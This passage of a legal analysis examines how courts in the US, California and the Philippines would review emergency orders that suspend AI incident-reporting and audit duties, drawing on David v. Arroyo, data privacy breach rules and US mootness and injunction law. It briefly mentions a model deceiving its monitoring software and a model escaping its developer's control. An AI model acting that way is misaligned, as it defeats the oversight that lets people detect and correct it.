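2. **The order to enforce "all the laws" and the President's own "decrees".** Arroyo's office had copied this wording from the elder Marcos's 1972 proclamation of martial law. The Court struck it down. A president cannot issue decrees with the force of statutes, even in an emergency, and may use soldiers only to enforce laws connected with lawless violence.
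3. **The declaration of a national emergency under Article XII, section 17.** The Court upheld the declaration but held that it did not let the President take over any business without a law from Congress.

The Court also struck the words "acts of terrorism" from the order that put the proclamation into effect. No statute then defined terrorism, so the President alone would have decided what counted. The Court held that the arrests of David and a companion, the breaking up of the rallies and the raid on the *Tribune* were unconstitutional.

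The third part of the ruling matters most for a safety duty. The President may declare a national emergency alone, but she needs authority from Congress to exercise emergency powers. The justices quoted *Youngstown*, the American steel mills case, for the same point. They reached this conclusion even though they had just accepted that the danger to the government was real. *David* concerned taking over companies rather than excusing them from a duty, but the Court reasoned that emergency powers in general belong to Congress, and that making law remains Congress's job however serious the crisis. Suspending a statute temporarily changes the law, so the rule should apply to that too.

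A challenger would gain little by denying that an emergency existed. In *David*, the Court defined an emergency as conditions "suddenly intensifying the degree of existing danger to life or well-being" beyond what people accept as normal. The justices thought the term could cover rebellions, economic crises, epidemics and typhoons. A serious cyberattack would probably qualify. A sudden turn in the AI rivalry with China might also qualify, since the definition expressly covers a known danger that gets worse. Glass leaves that question open for American courts.

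*David* helps challengers establish standing. The Court let opposition members of Congress sue because they claimed that the President had usurped legislative power. A legislator could make the same claim about an order suspending a statute, and would not need to prove that a missing report had hurt anyone. The Court was also willing to relax its standing rules for other citizens because the issue was important.

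### Powers that Congress has granted

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Congress used Article VI, section 23(2) to give President Duterte emergency powers. The Bayanihan to Heal as One Act of March 2020 listed those powers, limited them to three months and required weekly reports to Congress. He could move statutory deadlines for filing documents and paying taxes, to ease the burden on people under quarantine. This is close to the power a president would need to delay a safety report. A second Bayanihan Act, in September, granted a revised list of powers until Congress adjourned that December. For three years, it also eased the permit rules for building telecoms towers.

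A similar law for a cyber crisis could cover AI incident reports. The president would have a strong legal basis for using it to give companies under attack another week to report. Canceling the reports would be harder to defend, because moving a deadline still leaves the report due. Extending the deadline for companies that the crisis had not affected would also be doubtful if Congress had stated a purpose as specific as easing the burden of quarantine.

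Congress can also write an emergency power into an ordinary statute years in advance. A 1998 law on the oil industry lets the Department of Energy take over or direct oil companies in a national emergency. After two typhoons in 2009, President Arroyo used it to order oil companies to freeze their prices. Pilipinas Shell sued, and a trial judge temporarily blocked the freeze in November 2009, according to the Supreme Court of the Philippines' decision in *G.R. No. 209216* (2023). The government lifted the freeze within days.

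The trial judge later struck down the takeover clause because the statute declared no national policy for using it. An appeals court agreed that Congress had delegated the power improperly. In 2023 the Supreme Court reversed both rulings. According to *SC: DOE may Exercise President's Emergency Takeover Power over Oil Firms* (2024), the Court's summary of its decision, the energy secretary may hold this power as the president's "alter ego", but acts unlawfully if he goes against the president's instructions.

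The temporary order came within weeks, but the final ruling came more than 13 years after the freeze ended. In the 2023 case, the majority seems to have softened its view of who may bring such a challenge. Caguioa (2024), in *Separate Concurring Opinion*, notes that the majority first treated actual harm as necessary for a justiciable dispute, then adopted his position.

### The energy emergency of 2026

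President Marcos declared a one-year state of national energy emergency on 24 March 2026, after war between Iran, Israel and the United States closed the Strait of Hormuz. The Philippines gets about 98% of its oil from the Middle East. Malacañan Palace's *Executive Order No. 110* (2026) relies on section 25 of the Department of Energy Act of 1992, which lets the president declare a critically low energy supply, or an imminent danger of one, on the energy secretary's recommendation. The declaration allows the government to ration fuel and order conservation measures.

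The Palace maintained at the time that the country had no immediate fuel shortage (Hufana, 2026, *Philippines declares energy emergency amid surging fuel prices*). That statement would be a weak basis for a lawsuit, because an imminent danger is enough under the 1992 law.

The president claims very little new power in Executive Order 110. The order directs agencies to act "consistent with existing laws" and does not itself excuse anyone from a statutory duty. Around the same time, however, the government relaxed several rules, each on a different basis.

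| Measure | What it relaxed | Basis | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the electricity spot market, 26 March to 1 May | Normal market pricing | Section 30 of a 2001 electricity law, and Executive Order 110 | Energy Regulatory Commission |
| Allowing Euro II fuel | A cleaner fuel standard, for some users | A department circular from before Executive Order 110 | Department of Energy |
| Suspending excise taxes on cooking gas and kerosene | A duty to pay tax | A new statute, Republic Act 12316 | The President |
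| Allowing more work from home in economic zones | Conditions attached to tax incentives | Existing rules on "exceptional circumstances" | Fiscal Incentives Review Board |

The tax suspension is the best evidence of how the President's own lawyers saw his powers. He asked Congress for authority to suspend fuel taxes and did not claim that an emergency gave it to him. A House committee's version of the bill would have allowed a suspension if Dubai crude oil averaged at least $80 a barrel for a month or if a declared emergency pushed up pump prices (Flores, 2026). The law Congress passed lets the President temporarily suspend or reduce fuel taxes (Dela Rosa, *How the energy emergency and fuel tax relief law operates*, 2026). He then suspended the taxes on most cooking gas and kerosene (PwC, *Tax Alert No. 15*, 2026).

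The work-from-home measure also rested on an existing rule that let businesses take temporary steps in exceptional circumstances, and the board treated the energy emergency as such a circumstance, according to the Department of Finance's *FIRB allows temporary WFH for ecozone businesses amid national energy emergency*.

The fuel measure looks most like suspending a safety duty, because the Euro IV standard protects people from pollution and Euro II fuel contains more sulfur than that standard normally allows. The department called its circular "temporary and controlled", BusinessWorld (2026) reported. The circular limited the fuel to vehicles from 2015 or earlier, traditional jeepneys, power plants, generators and ships, according to Reuters' *Philippines allows temporary use of dirtier fuel amid the Middle East crisis* (2026). Power Philippines' *DOE allows temporary use of Euro II fuel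 to secure supply* (2026) reported that the Euro IV standard stayed in force for everyone else.

Those limits would help the department answer a claim that it had acted arbitrarily, but not a claim that no statute let it relax the standard. The department announced the circular two days before the President declared the emergency, so it could not have relied on the declaration for its authority.

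The Energy Regulatory Commission had clear statutory authority to suspend the spot market, but its decision to do so is open to question. Section 30 lets it suspend the market in "national and international security emergencies or natural calamities". In *From Reactionary to Ready*, a University of the Philippines paper, Salonga (2026) argues that the commission mostly carried out the Department of Energy's wishes. Executive Order 110 lets the department only recommend a suspension, but the department's guidelines effectively directed one. The commission issued its order the same day, citing the department's letter and section 5 of the executive order.

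The suspension also seems to have missed its goal of saving oil and gas. Output from plants burning those fuels rose about 20%, from 369 gigawatt-hours in the last week of February to 442 in late April, and coal output rose 18%. Salonga adds that nobody had set conditions for reopening the market, and that the commission reopened it because prolonged price controls could distort customers' charges.

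A court would probably not have called this grave abuse of discretion. The commission found for itself that immediate action was necessary, section 30 gave it the power even though the order cited other authority, and a measure can fail without being arbitrary. But Salonga's criticism would matter more if a regulator excused AI companies from a safety duty on the day the Palace asked for it. A challenger could then argue that the Palace had made a decision Congress gave to the regulator.

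No court challenge to Executive Order 110 appears to have been reported.

### AI duties and breach notices

In 2025 the Philippines had no statute that imposed safety duties on developers of frontier AI models, so a president had no such duties to suspend. Senator Pia Cayetano's Senate Bill No. 25, filed that year, would regulate AI and create a national commission for it, and other members had filed narrower bills. The current Congress sits until mid-2028, so one of these bills may have become law since. A litigant should first check whether one has, and if so, whether it contains an emergency clause.

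AI companies do have duties under general laws, above all the Data Privacy Act of 2012. The National Privacy Commission, which enforces the Act, issued guidance in 2024 on how the Act applies to AI systems that process personal data. The duty most like incident reporting is breach notification. A company must promptly notify the commission and the people affected when it reasonably believes that an intruder has obtained sensitive personal information and that this creates a real risk of serious harm. The commission's rules set a 72-hour deadline. Intentionally concealing such a breach is a crime.

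Breach notification is narrower than the duties in SB 53. A company whose model deceived its monitoring software would have nothing to report under the Data Privacy Act unless someone's personal data leaked.

Congress also wrote exceptions into the Act and left most of those decisions to the commission. The commission may exempt a company from notifying people if, in its reasonable judgment, notification would not serve the public interest or the interests of the people affected. It may also postpone notification that could hinder a criminal investigation. The company may delay notification only as long as it needs to establish the scope of the breach, prevent further disclosures or restore its systems.

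### When lifting the duty would be grave abuse

Suppose intruders trick an AI assistant at a hospital chain in Cebu into revealing thousands of patient records. The next day the President cites a cyber crisis abroad and excuses every company in the country from breach notification for 90 days.

That order would very probably be a grave abuse of discretion. The Data Privacy Act gives the president no power to suspend it, and after *David*, declaring an emergency does not create that power. A court could annul the order without examining the crisis. A separate opinion in the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *G.R. No. 249678* (2024), a case about an executive order on energy projects, treated similar claims as matters for the Court's expanded power of review. Those claims were that the energy order exceeded the president's authority and contradicted regulatory statutes.

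The patients would have the most direct injury of anyone who might sue, since the law entitles them to a warning that could help them avoid fraud. But the order would also keep them from learning about the injury, so a member of Congress or a privacy group might have to sue first.

If the commission postponed the hospital's notices for two weeks because the police were close to catching the intruders, a court would almost certainly let the decision stand, because the statute allows postponement and Congress had that reason in mind. The commission could probably also extend its own 72-hour deadline to ten days during a wave of attacks, because the Act requires only that companies act "promptly". An extension to ninety days would be hard to reconcile with that word.

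A 90-day exemption for all AI companies, signed by the commission at the President's request, would be a closer case. The exemption clause refers to a company and its breach, which suggests that the commission should consider each company separately. The clause also calls for the commission's own judgment. The government would answer that the President controls the executive branch. But Congress made the commission an independent body, and the extent of the President's control over such a body is open to dispute. If the commission's file contained only a letter from the Palace, a court would be quite likely to find grave abuse of discretion. A technical report explaining why early notices were helping the attackers might save a shorter exemption.

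The challenger's position would be weakest if Congress passed a law like the Bayanihan Acts that let the president move breach notification deadlines during a cyber emergency. An order that outlasted the law or waived the duty completely would still exceed the power granted. If the order stayed within those limits, the government would ask the court to apply the *Zamora* test, which requires the challenger to show that the decision had no factual basis at all. The challenger could reply that *Zamora* concerned a commander in chief's use of troops, and that a civilian order under a statute with conditions deserves stricter review. Even under stricter review, judges would not strike down the order just because they thought the patients would have been safer with a warning.

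## A worked case, from the suspension order to the remedy

In this hypothetical case, a rival country releases an AI model that outperforms every American one. A head of government cites that advance, declares an emergency, and suspends for 180 days frontier developers' duties to report critical incidents and undergo outside audits. The order lasts twice as long as the Thursday order and responds to competition rather than an attack.

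Suppose a US president, California's governor and a Philippine president each sign such an order. The governor acts under real statutes, while each president acts under an assumed AI safety act, which neither country has passed. The act requires developers to report critical incidents to the government in confidence within 72 hours, and to have a licensed auditor examine each new frontier model before release. It also lets the president suspend any duty under the act during a national emergency, where this is necessary to deal with the emergency.

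### The US President's order

The best plaintiff is an audit firm. On day 3 the Commerce Department publishes a notice that developers owe no reports or audits, and on day 5 a developer cancels its contract with the firm. Such contracts may soon exist even without a statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The firm sues the department under the APA in the federal district court in Washington, and challenges the notice instead of the President's order.

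The judge would probably let the firm sue over the audits, since it has lost a known sum and the act licenses auditors. But a plaintiff in federal court needs standing for each thing it asks the court to undo, and the missing incident reports cost the firm nothing. A researcher could not sue over the reports instead, because they are confidential. The suspension of reporting might therefore stay in place without any judge considering it.

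The judge would probably not decide whether a rival's advance is a national emergency, but could decide whether suspending audits is "necessary" to deal with it. An audit before release could delay a launch by weeks, which matters in a race, whereas filing an incident report would hardly slow anyone down. The government can therefore defend suspending audits much more easily than suspending reports. That is a problem for the firm, because only the suspension of audits has a plaintiff.

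The judge would probably uphold the suspension if the department's file contains evidence, predating the order, that audits delay launches. If the file contains no evidence, the firm should win. The least certain step is how closely the judge would examine necessity, because the act does not say whose judgment of it counts.

The order might also suspend fewer duties than it appears to. Three serious frontier AI bills were before Congress in early December 2026, and Hashim and colleagues note that none of them would override stronger state laws. If the assumed act took the same approach, developers would still have to file incident reports with California.

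### The governor's order

SB 53 does not require outside audits, so in California the order suspends only the incident reporting duty. A large developer that promised audits in its own framework would still have to keep that promise. The safety engineer asks a superior court for a writ of mandate, which directs officials to perform a legal duty. She names the governor and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports. The court would probably relax the standing rules for her, and the political question doctrine is unlikely to bar her suit.

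Her best argument is that the order does not describe an emergency under California law. The statute requires a disaster or extreme peril within the state, and a better AI model in another country is neither. She would probably win against an order that mentioned only competition.

The governor could sign a new order the next day, declaring that the rival's model could be used to attack California's hospitals and power grid. The engineer would then have to argue that incident reports do not hinder the state's response. The least certain step is whether the court would examine the basis for what the governor "determines and declares". The pending suit over duplexes in the Los Angeles burn areas may settle that question before an AI case raises it.

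### The Philippine president's order

An opposition member of Congress files a Rule 65 petition directly in the Supreme Court against the executive secretary and the department that carries out the order. She argues that the President has exceeded the power Congress granted and so taken over part of Congress's work. Under *David v. Arroyo*, she would probably have standing to challenge the suspension of both duties.

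The Court would have to decide whether the President gravely abused his discretion. The petitioner could argue that the clause itself is invalid, because the Constitution lets Congress grant emergency powers only for a limited period and this clause has no time limit. The government would respond by citing the 2023 oil ruling, in which the Court accepted a standing emergency power.

The President would have more trouble connecting the order to the emergency. The Philippines isn't racing to build frontier models, so he would have to say that lighter duties keep foreign developers investing there, or that the country depends on an ally staying ahead. Neither reason justifies suspending reports of dangerous incidents to the government. The petitioner would probably win on the reports and might win on the audits. The least certain part is which test the Court would apply. Under *Zamora*, almost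 any factual basis would save the order, but the Court might not extend that leniency from the deployment of soldiers to the regulation of software companies.

### The calendar

The day counts after the suit are estimates.

| Step | US President | California's governor | Philippine President |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Day 0, agency notice on day 3 | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Suit | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 10 |
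| First ruling on interim relief | About day 40 | About day 40 | Between days 20 and 40 |
| Appeal over interim relief | About day 75 | About day 75 | None, since the case began in the highest court |
| Expiry or renewal | Day 180 | Day 180 | Day 180 |
| Final ruling | Trial court around day 180, appeals a year or more later | Trial court around day 180, appeals a year or more later | Anywhere from day 70 to well over a year |

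President Trump's replacement tariffs are a real American example of how long court review can take for a measure of similar length. On 20 February 2026, the day the Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs, he ordered a 10% tariff on most imports under section 122 of the Trade Act. Skadden's *US Trade Court Strikes Down Section 122 Tariffs* (2026) explains that the section allows such tariffs for no more than 150 days. The trade court ruled against him on 7 May, 76 days after the order. On day 111, an appeals court let the government keep collecting the tariff during the appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court allows Trump to collect 10% global tariffs for now* (2026). The tariff expired on 24 July, and the appeal was still undecided that autumn.

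Anthropic's case against the Pentagon moved faster at first. The company sued on 9 March 2026, the Miami Herald reports, and Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction within weeks. She issued her final ruling on 27 August, 171 days after the company sued. At that speed, an audit firm that sued on day 10 would get its judgment on day 181, one day after the order expired.

In California, an appeal can cause further delay because it ordinarily puts a writ of mandate on hold unless a court directs otherwise. The Philippine Supreme Court can act quickly, and it decided *David* 68 days after President Arroyo's proclamation. But it has no special deadline for emergency cases outside martial law.

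### If the order ends first

A federal court may decide only live disputes. Once the audit duty is back, the government will say that the firm's case is moot.

This happened to an earlier version of President Trump's travel restrictions. In March 2017 he suspended entry from six countries for 90 days, and trial judges blocked the order. The suspension expired before the Supreme Court could hear arguments. In *Trump v. International Refugee Assistance Project* (2017), the justices declared the dispute over the suspension moot and vacated the appeals court's ruling against the President, so the challengers lost that ruling as a precedent.

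Federal courts make an exception to mootness for disputes that are capable of repetition yet evade review. The plaintiff must show that the measure is too short for the courts to finish reviewing it, and that it can reasonably expect to face the measure again. The firm would easily meet the first condition, because in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016) the Supreme Court considered even two years too short. For the second, it would need evidence such as a renewal, a similar earlier order, or a statement that the President would do the same if the rival advanced again.

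The tariff challengers don't need this exception. Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* explains that their appeal still matters after the expiry because the government might owe importers refunds. The APA does not provide damages, so the audit firm could not keep its case from becoming moot by seeking its lost fee from the department.

The firm is in a better position if the President withdraws the order early, because the government then has to show that it won't return to the challenged conduct. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken a man off the No Fly List and said they would not put him back on it based on the information they currently had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not make his case moot. A president can therefore avoid a ruling more easily by letting a short order expire than by cancelling a long one.

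An order can also end before anyone sues. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to two new Anthropic models. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models worldwide. It worked with the government instead of suing, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

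California courts have more freedom to decide expired disputes of broad public interest, as they did in *Ghost Golf*. The Philippine Supreme Court also has more freedom to decide expired disputes. The risk of repetition was only one of its grounds for deciding *David* after the emergency had ended, so the legislator would not have to show that a second order would affect her. But the Court can still decline to rule, as it did in the case of the 2009 martial law proclamation.

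### What a court can order in the meantime

A preliminary injunction would preserve the audit duty while the case continued. To get one, the firm must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm no later ruling can repair, and that fairness and the public interest favor an injunction. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted restrictions on Navy sonar training off California even though the noise might injure whales, because the public's interest in trained sailors outweighed that risk. The government would make the same public-interest argument about an AI race.

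Even if the firm won, the injunction might protect very few people. *Trump v. CASA* (2025) arose from President Trump's order limiting birthright citizenship, which several judges had blocked for everyone in the country. Six justices held that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress gave federal courts. A judge may block a policy only as far as necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief, although others may benefit incidentally.

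The tariff case shows how narrow an injunction can be. The trade court held the section 122 tariff unlawful but stopped its collection from only three importers, so everyone else kept paying, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 122 tariff remains in place following appeals court ruling*. Another 23 states got no relief because they had not imported anything themselves and so lacked standing, as the National Association of Manufacturers' *Court Rules Against Section 122 Tariffs, Order Halted* reports. A similar injunction for the audit firm might restore the duty only for the developer that canceled the firm's contract. That developer would have to wait for an audit while its competitors released their models, and it would be reluctant to hire the firm again.

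Courts have continued to issue universal injunctions since *CASA*. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counts 34 cases with such injunctions in the months before the ruling, 14 of which still had one in effect a year later, and 16 new cases since. *CASA* also left room for broader injunctions for states, which may need them to get complete relief. If the assumed act required every incident report to go to California as well as Commerce, an injunction covering one developer would still leave California without the other developers' reports.

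The firm's better remedy is to have the court cancel the Commerce notice itself, because then no developer could rely on it. Under the APA, courts must "set aside" unlawful agency action and may postpone an action while they review it. Just Security's *Pathways to "universal" relief after Trump v. CASA* explains that the D.C. Circuit treats cancellation, or vacatur, as the ordinary result even when only one plaintiff sues.

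This route is fairly secure in Washington, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it. Lubbers notes in *Universal Injunctions Are Severely Limited, But What About Universal Vacatur?* that a footnote in *CASA* expressly leaves open whether the APA authorizes vacatur. Justice Gorsuch has doubted that it does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act*. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) reports that, for now, trial courts continue to postpone and set aside agency actions for everyone.

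If the president's order needs no agency notice, vacatur is unavailable because the president is not an agency under the APA. The firm's remaining remedy would be an injunction, which *CASA* would limit.

*CASA* interprets a federal statute about federal courts, so it would not restrict the California judge. A writ requiring the emergency office to disregard the governor's order would restore the reporting duty for every developer in the state.

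In the Philippines, the legislator would ask for a temporary restraining order. A trial court's order lasts at most 20 days and a Court of Appeals order at most 60, but the Supreme Court can keep its own in force until it decides otherwise. The Supreme Court suspended the Cybercrime Prevention Act on 9 October 2012, six days after the law took effect. The order was to last 120 days, but the Court extended it and did not rule on the law until February 2014, in *Disini v. Secretary of Justice*. Nobody had to obey the law during that time, whereas a restraining order against the AI suspension would require every developer to report and undergo audits again.

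### What a ruling cannot restore

Suppose the developer releases its new model on day 95 without an audit. If the firm wins on day 181, the judge can restore the duty, but the auditor will examine a model that the public has used for nearly three months. If the developer published the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. If the developer altered the model or deleted test records, the auditor may never learn what an examination before release would have found.

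Late incident reports are more useful, because officials can still study them for patterns, though they can't serve as warnings. A developer would also have a good argument against penalties for the missing months, since the government had told it that its duties were suspended.

The firm should therefore ask in its first week for an order to preserve the release version and the test logs. It would probably have to bring the developer into the case or serve it with a subpoena. Preserving files doesn't slow a launch, so a judge unwilling to block the suspension might still grant the order.

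### Secret evidence

The government may say that its best evidence about the rival's model came from spies. A federal judge can read such evidence privately, without the firm's lawyers. Officials can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of the case altogether. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without any judge reading it.

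A judge should first ask whether the case depends on secret evidence. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the government submitted classified evidence to defend a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law using only the public record, and Justice Gorsuch welcomed this because TikTok's lawyers had not seen the classified evidence. In the audit firm's case, the strength of the rival's model may be secret, but the firm can accept the government's description of the rival and dispute only how long an audit takes, which is not secret.

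Philippine practice gives the challenger more access to confidential evidence. In *Lansang*, the detainees' lawyers attended closed briefings and questioned the generals who gave them, and the legislator could ask for the same access. A California judge can examine confidential state records in chambers, but the governor may be relying on federal intelligence that he has no power to release.

Sometimes the order itself is secret. Just Security noted that in June the government did not publish its order to Anthropic or the reason and legal basis for it. An auditor who loses a contract because of an unpublished order would first have to sue to read it.

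### Changing one feature of the clause

The assumed clause does not specify who decides what is necessary, how long a suspension may last, or whether courts may review it. Here is how each change, made on its own, would probably affect the US firm and the Philippine legislator.

| Change | US audit firm | Philippine legislator |
|---|---|---|
| None | Could win or lose | Probably wins on reports, may win on audits |
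| Trigger limited to a cyberattack on a developer | Probably wins | Very probably wins |
| Written findings for each suspended duty | Wins if they are missing, but the President can add them | Much the same |
| Limit of 30 days | No stronger on the law, and likelier to end up moot | No stronger on the law, but the Court can still rule afterward |
| Express review, with a 30-day deadline | Gets a ruling in time, on audits only | Gets a ruling in time, on both duties |
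| Review barred | Very probably loses | Little change |

A defined trigger helps most because a judge can compare the order with it. If the trigger is an attack, for example, a rival's better model doesn't meet it, however alarming the model is. But definitions can become harder to apply over time. Section 122, written in 1974, allows tariffs for "large and serious United States balance-of-payments deficits". The trade court majority thought the modern trade figures the government cited did not fit that phrase. The appeals court said the majority's view "may be incorrect", Mondaq reports. If judges disagree about a term economists have used for decades, they may well disagree about "frontier model" or "loss of control" a few years after Congress puts those terms in a statute.

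Written findings mainly take up the government's time. They would be more useful if the clause required the President to publish them before the suspension began, because a judge could then disregard reasons that officials added later. The findings would also force him to defend suspending incident reports separately from suspending audits.

A short time limit reduces the harm but makes a final judgment less likely. Congress could avoid most of that problem by forbidding renewal without a new vote. Even then, a president may rely on another statute. When the section 122 tariff expired, the administration imposed new tariffs on goods from 60 economies under section 301 of the same act.

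A provision expressly allowing judicial review would spare the firm most of the argument over which law lets it sue. But Congress can't give standing to someone the order has not injured, so there would still be no one who could sue over the reporting half. Requiring the government to publish a summary of each incident would help more, because a researcher denied that summary could rely on *FEC v. Akins* to establish standing.

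The two countries would differ most over a clause barring judicial review. An American judge would probably treat it like the clause for border barriers and hear only constitutional claims. The Philippine Supreme Court could still decide whether the President had gravely abused his discretion, because a statute cannot remove a duty that the Constitution gives the courts.

### A judge's approval before the government acts

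In all three versions of the case, the order takes effect at once and the challenger has to contest it afterward. Anthropic has proposed the reverse for orders that stop AI models. The company confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft.

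The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the halt, and no other federal agency could stop a model on its own, according to Business Today.

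Other bills would let officials act first. The AI Kill Switch Act would fine companies up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order from the Department of Homeland Security, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. The draft SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost immediately, although most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

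Anthropic has an obvious interest in its version, since a government order in June led it to disable its newest models for every customer. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval protects a developer from a mistaken shutdown, but it also keeps a dangerous model running while the judge reviews the case.

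Requiring a judge's approval before safety duties are suspended would have the opposite effect on safety. The duties would stay in force until the government had persuaded the judge, so a delay would mean a few more audits and reports, and the audit firm would not have to rush to get a ruling before the order expired. Published accounts of Anthropic's draft do not describe a prior-approval requirement for lifting duties. Congress could add one, with an exception allowing a suspension to run for a few days without approval while an attack is in progress.

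The rule would also need a provision for requests that developers do not oppose. A developer will usually oppose a government request to halt its model, but developers may welcome a request to excuse them from audits. The judge would then hear from only one side, and a federal court may not have a real dispute to decide. Congress could reduce that risk by giving licensed auditors notice of the request and a right to oppose it, since they would lose work if the judge granted it.
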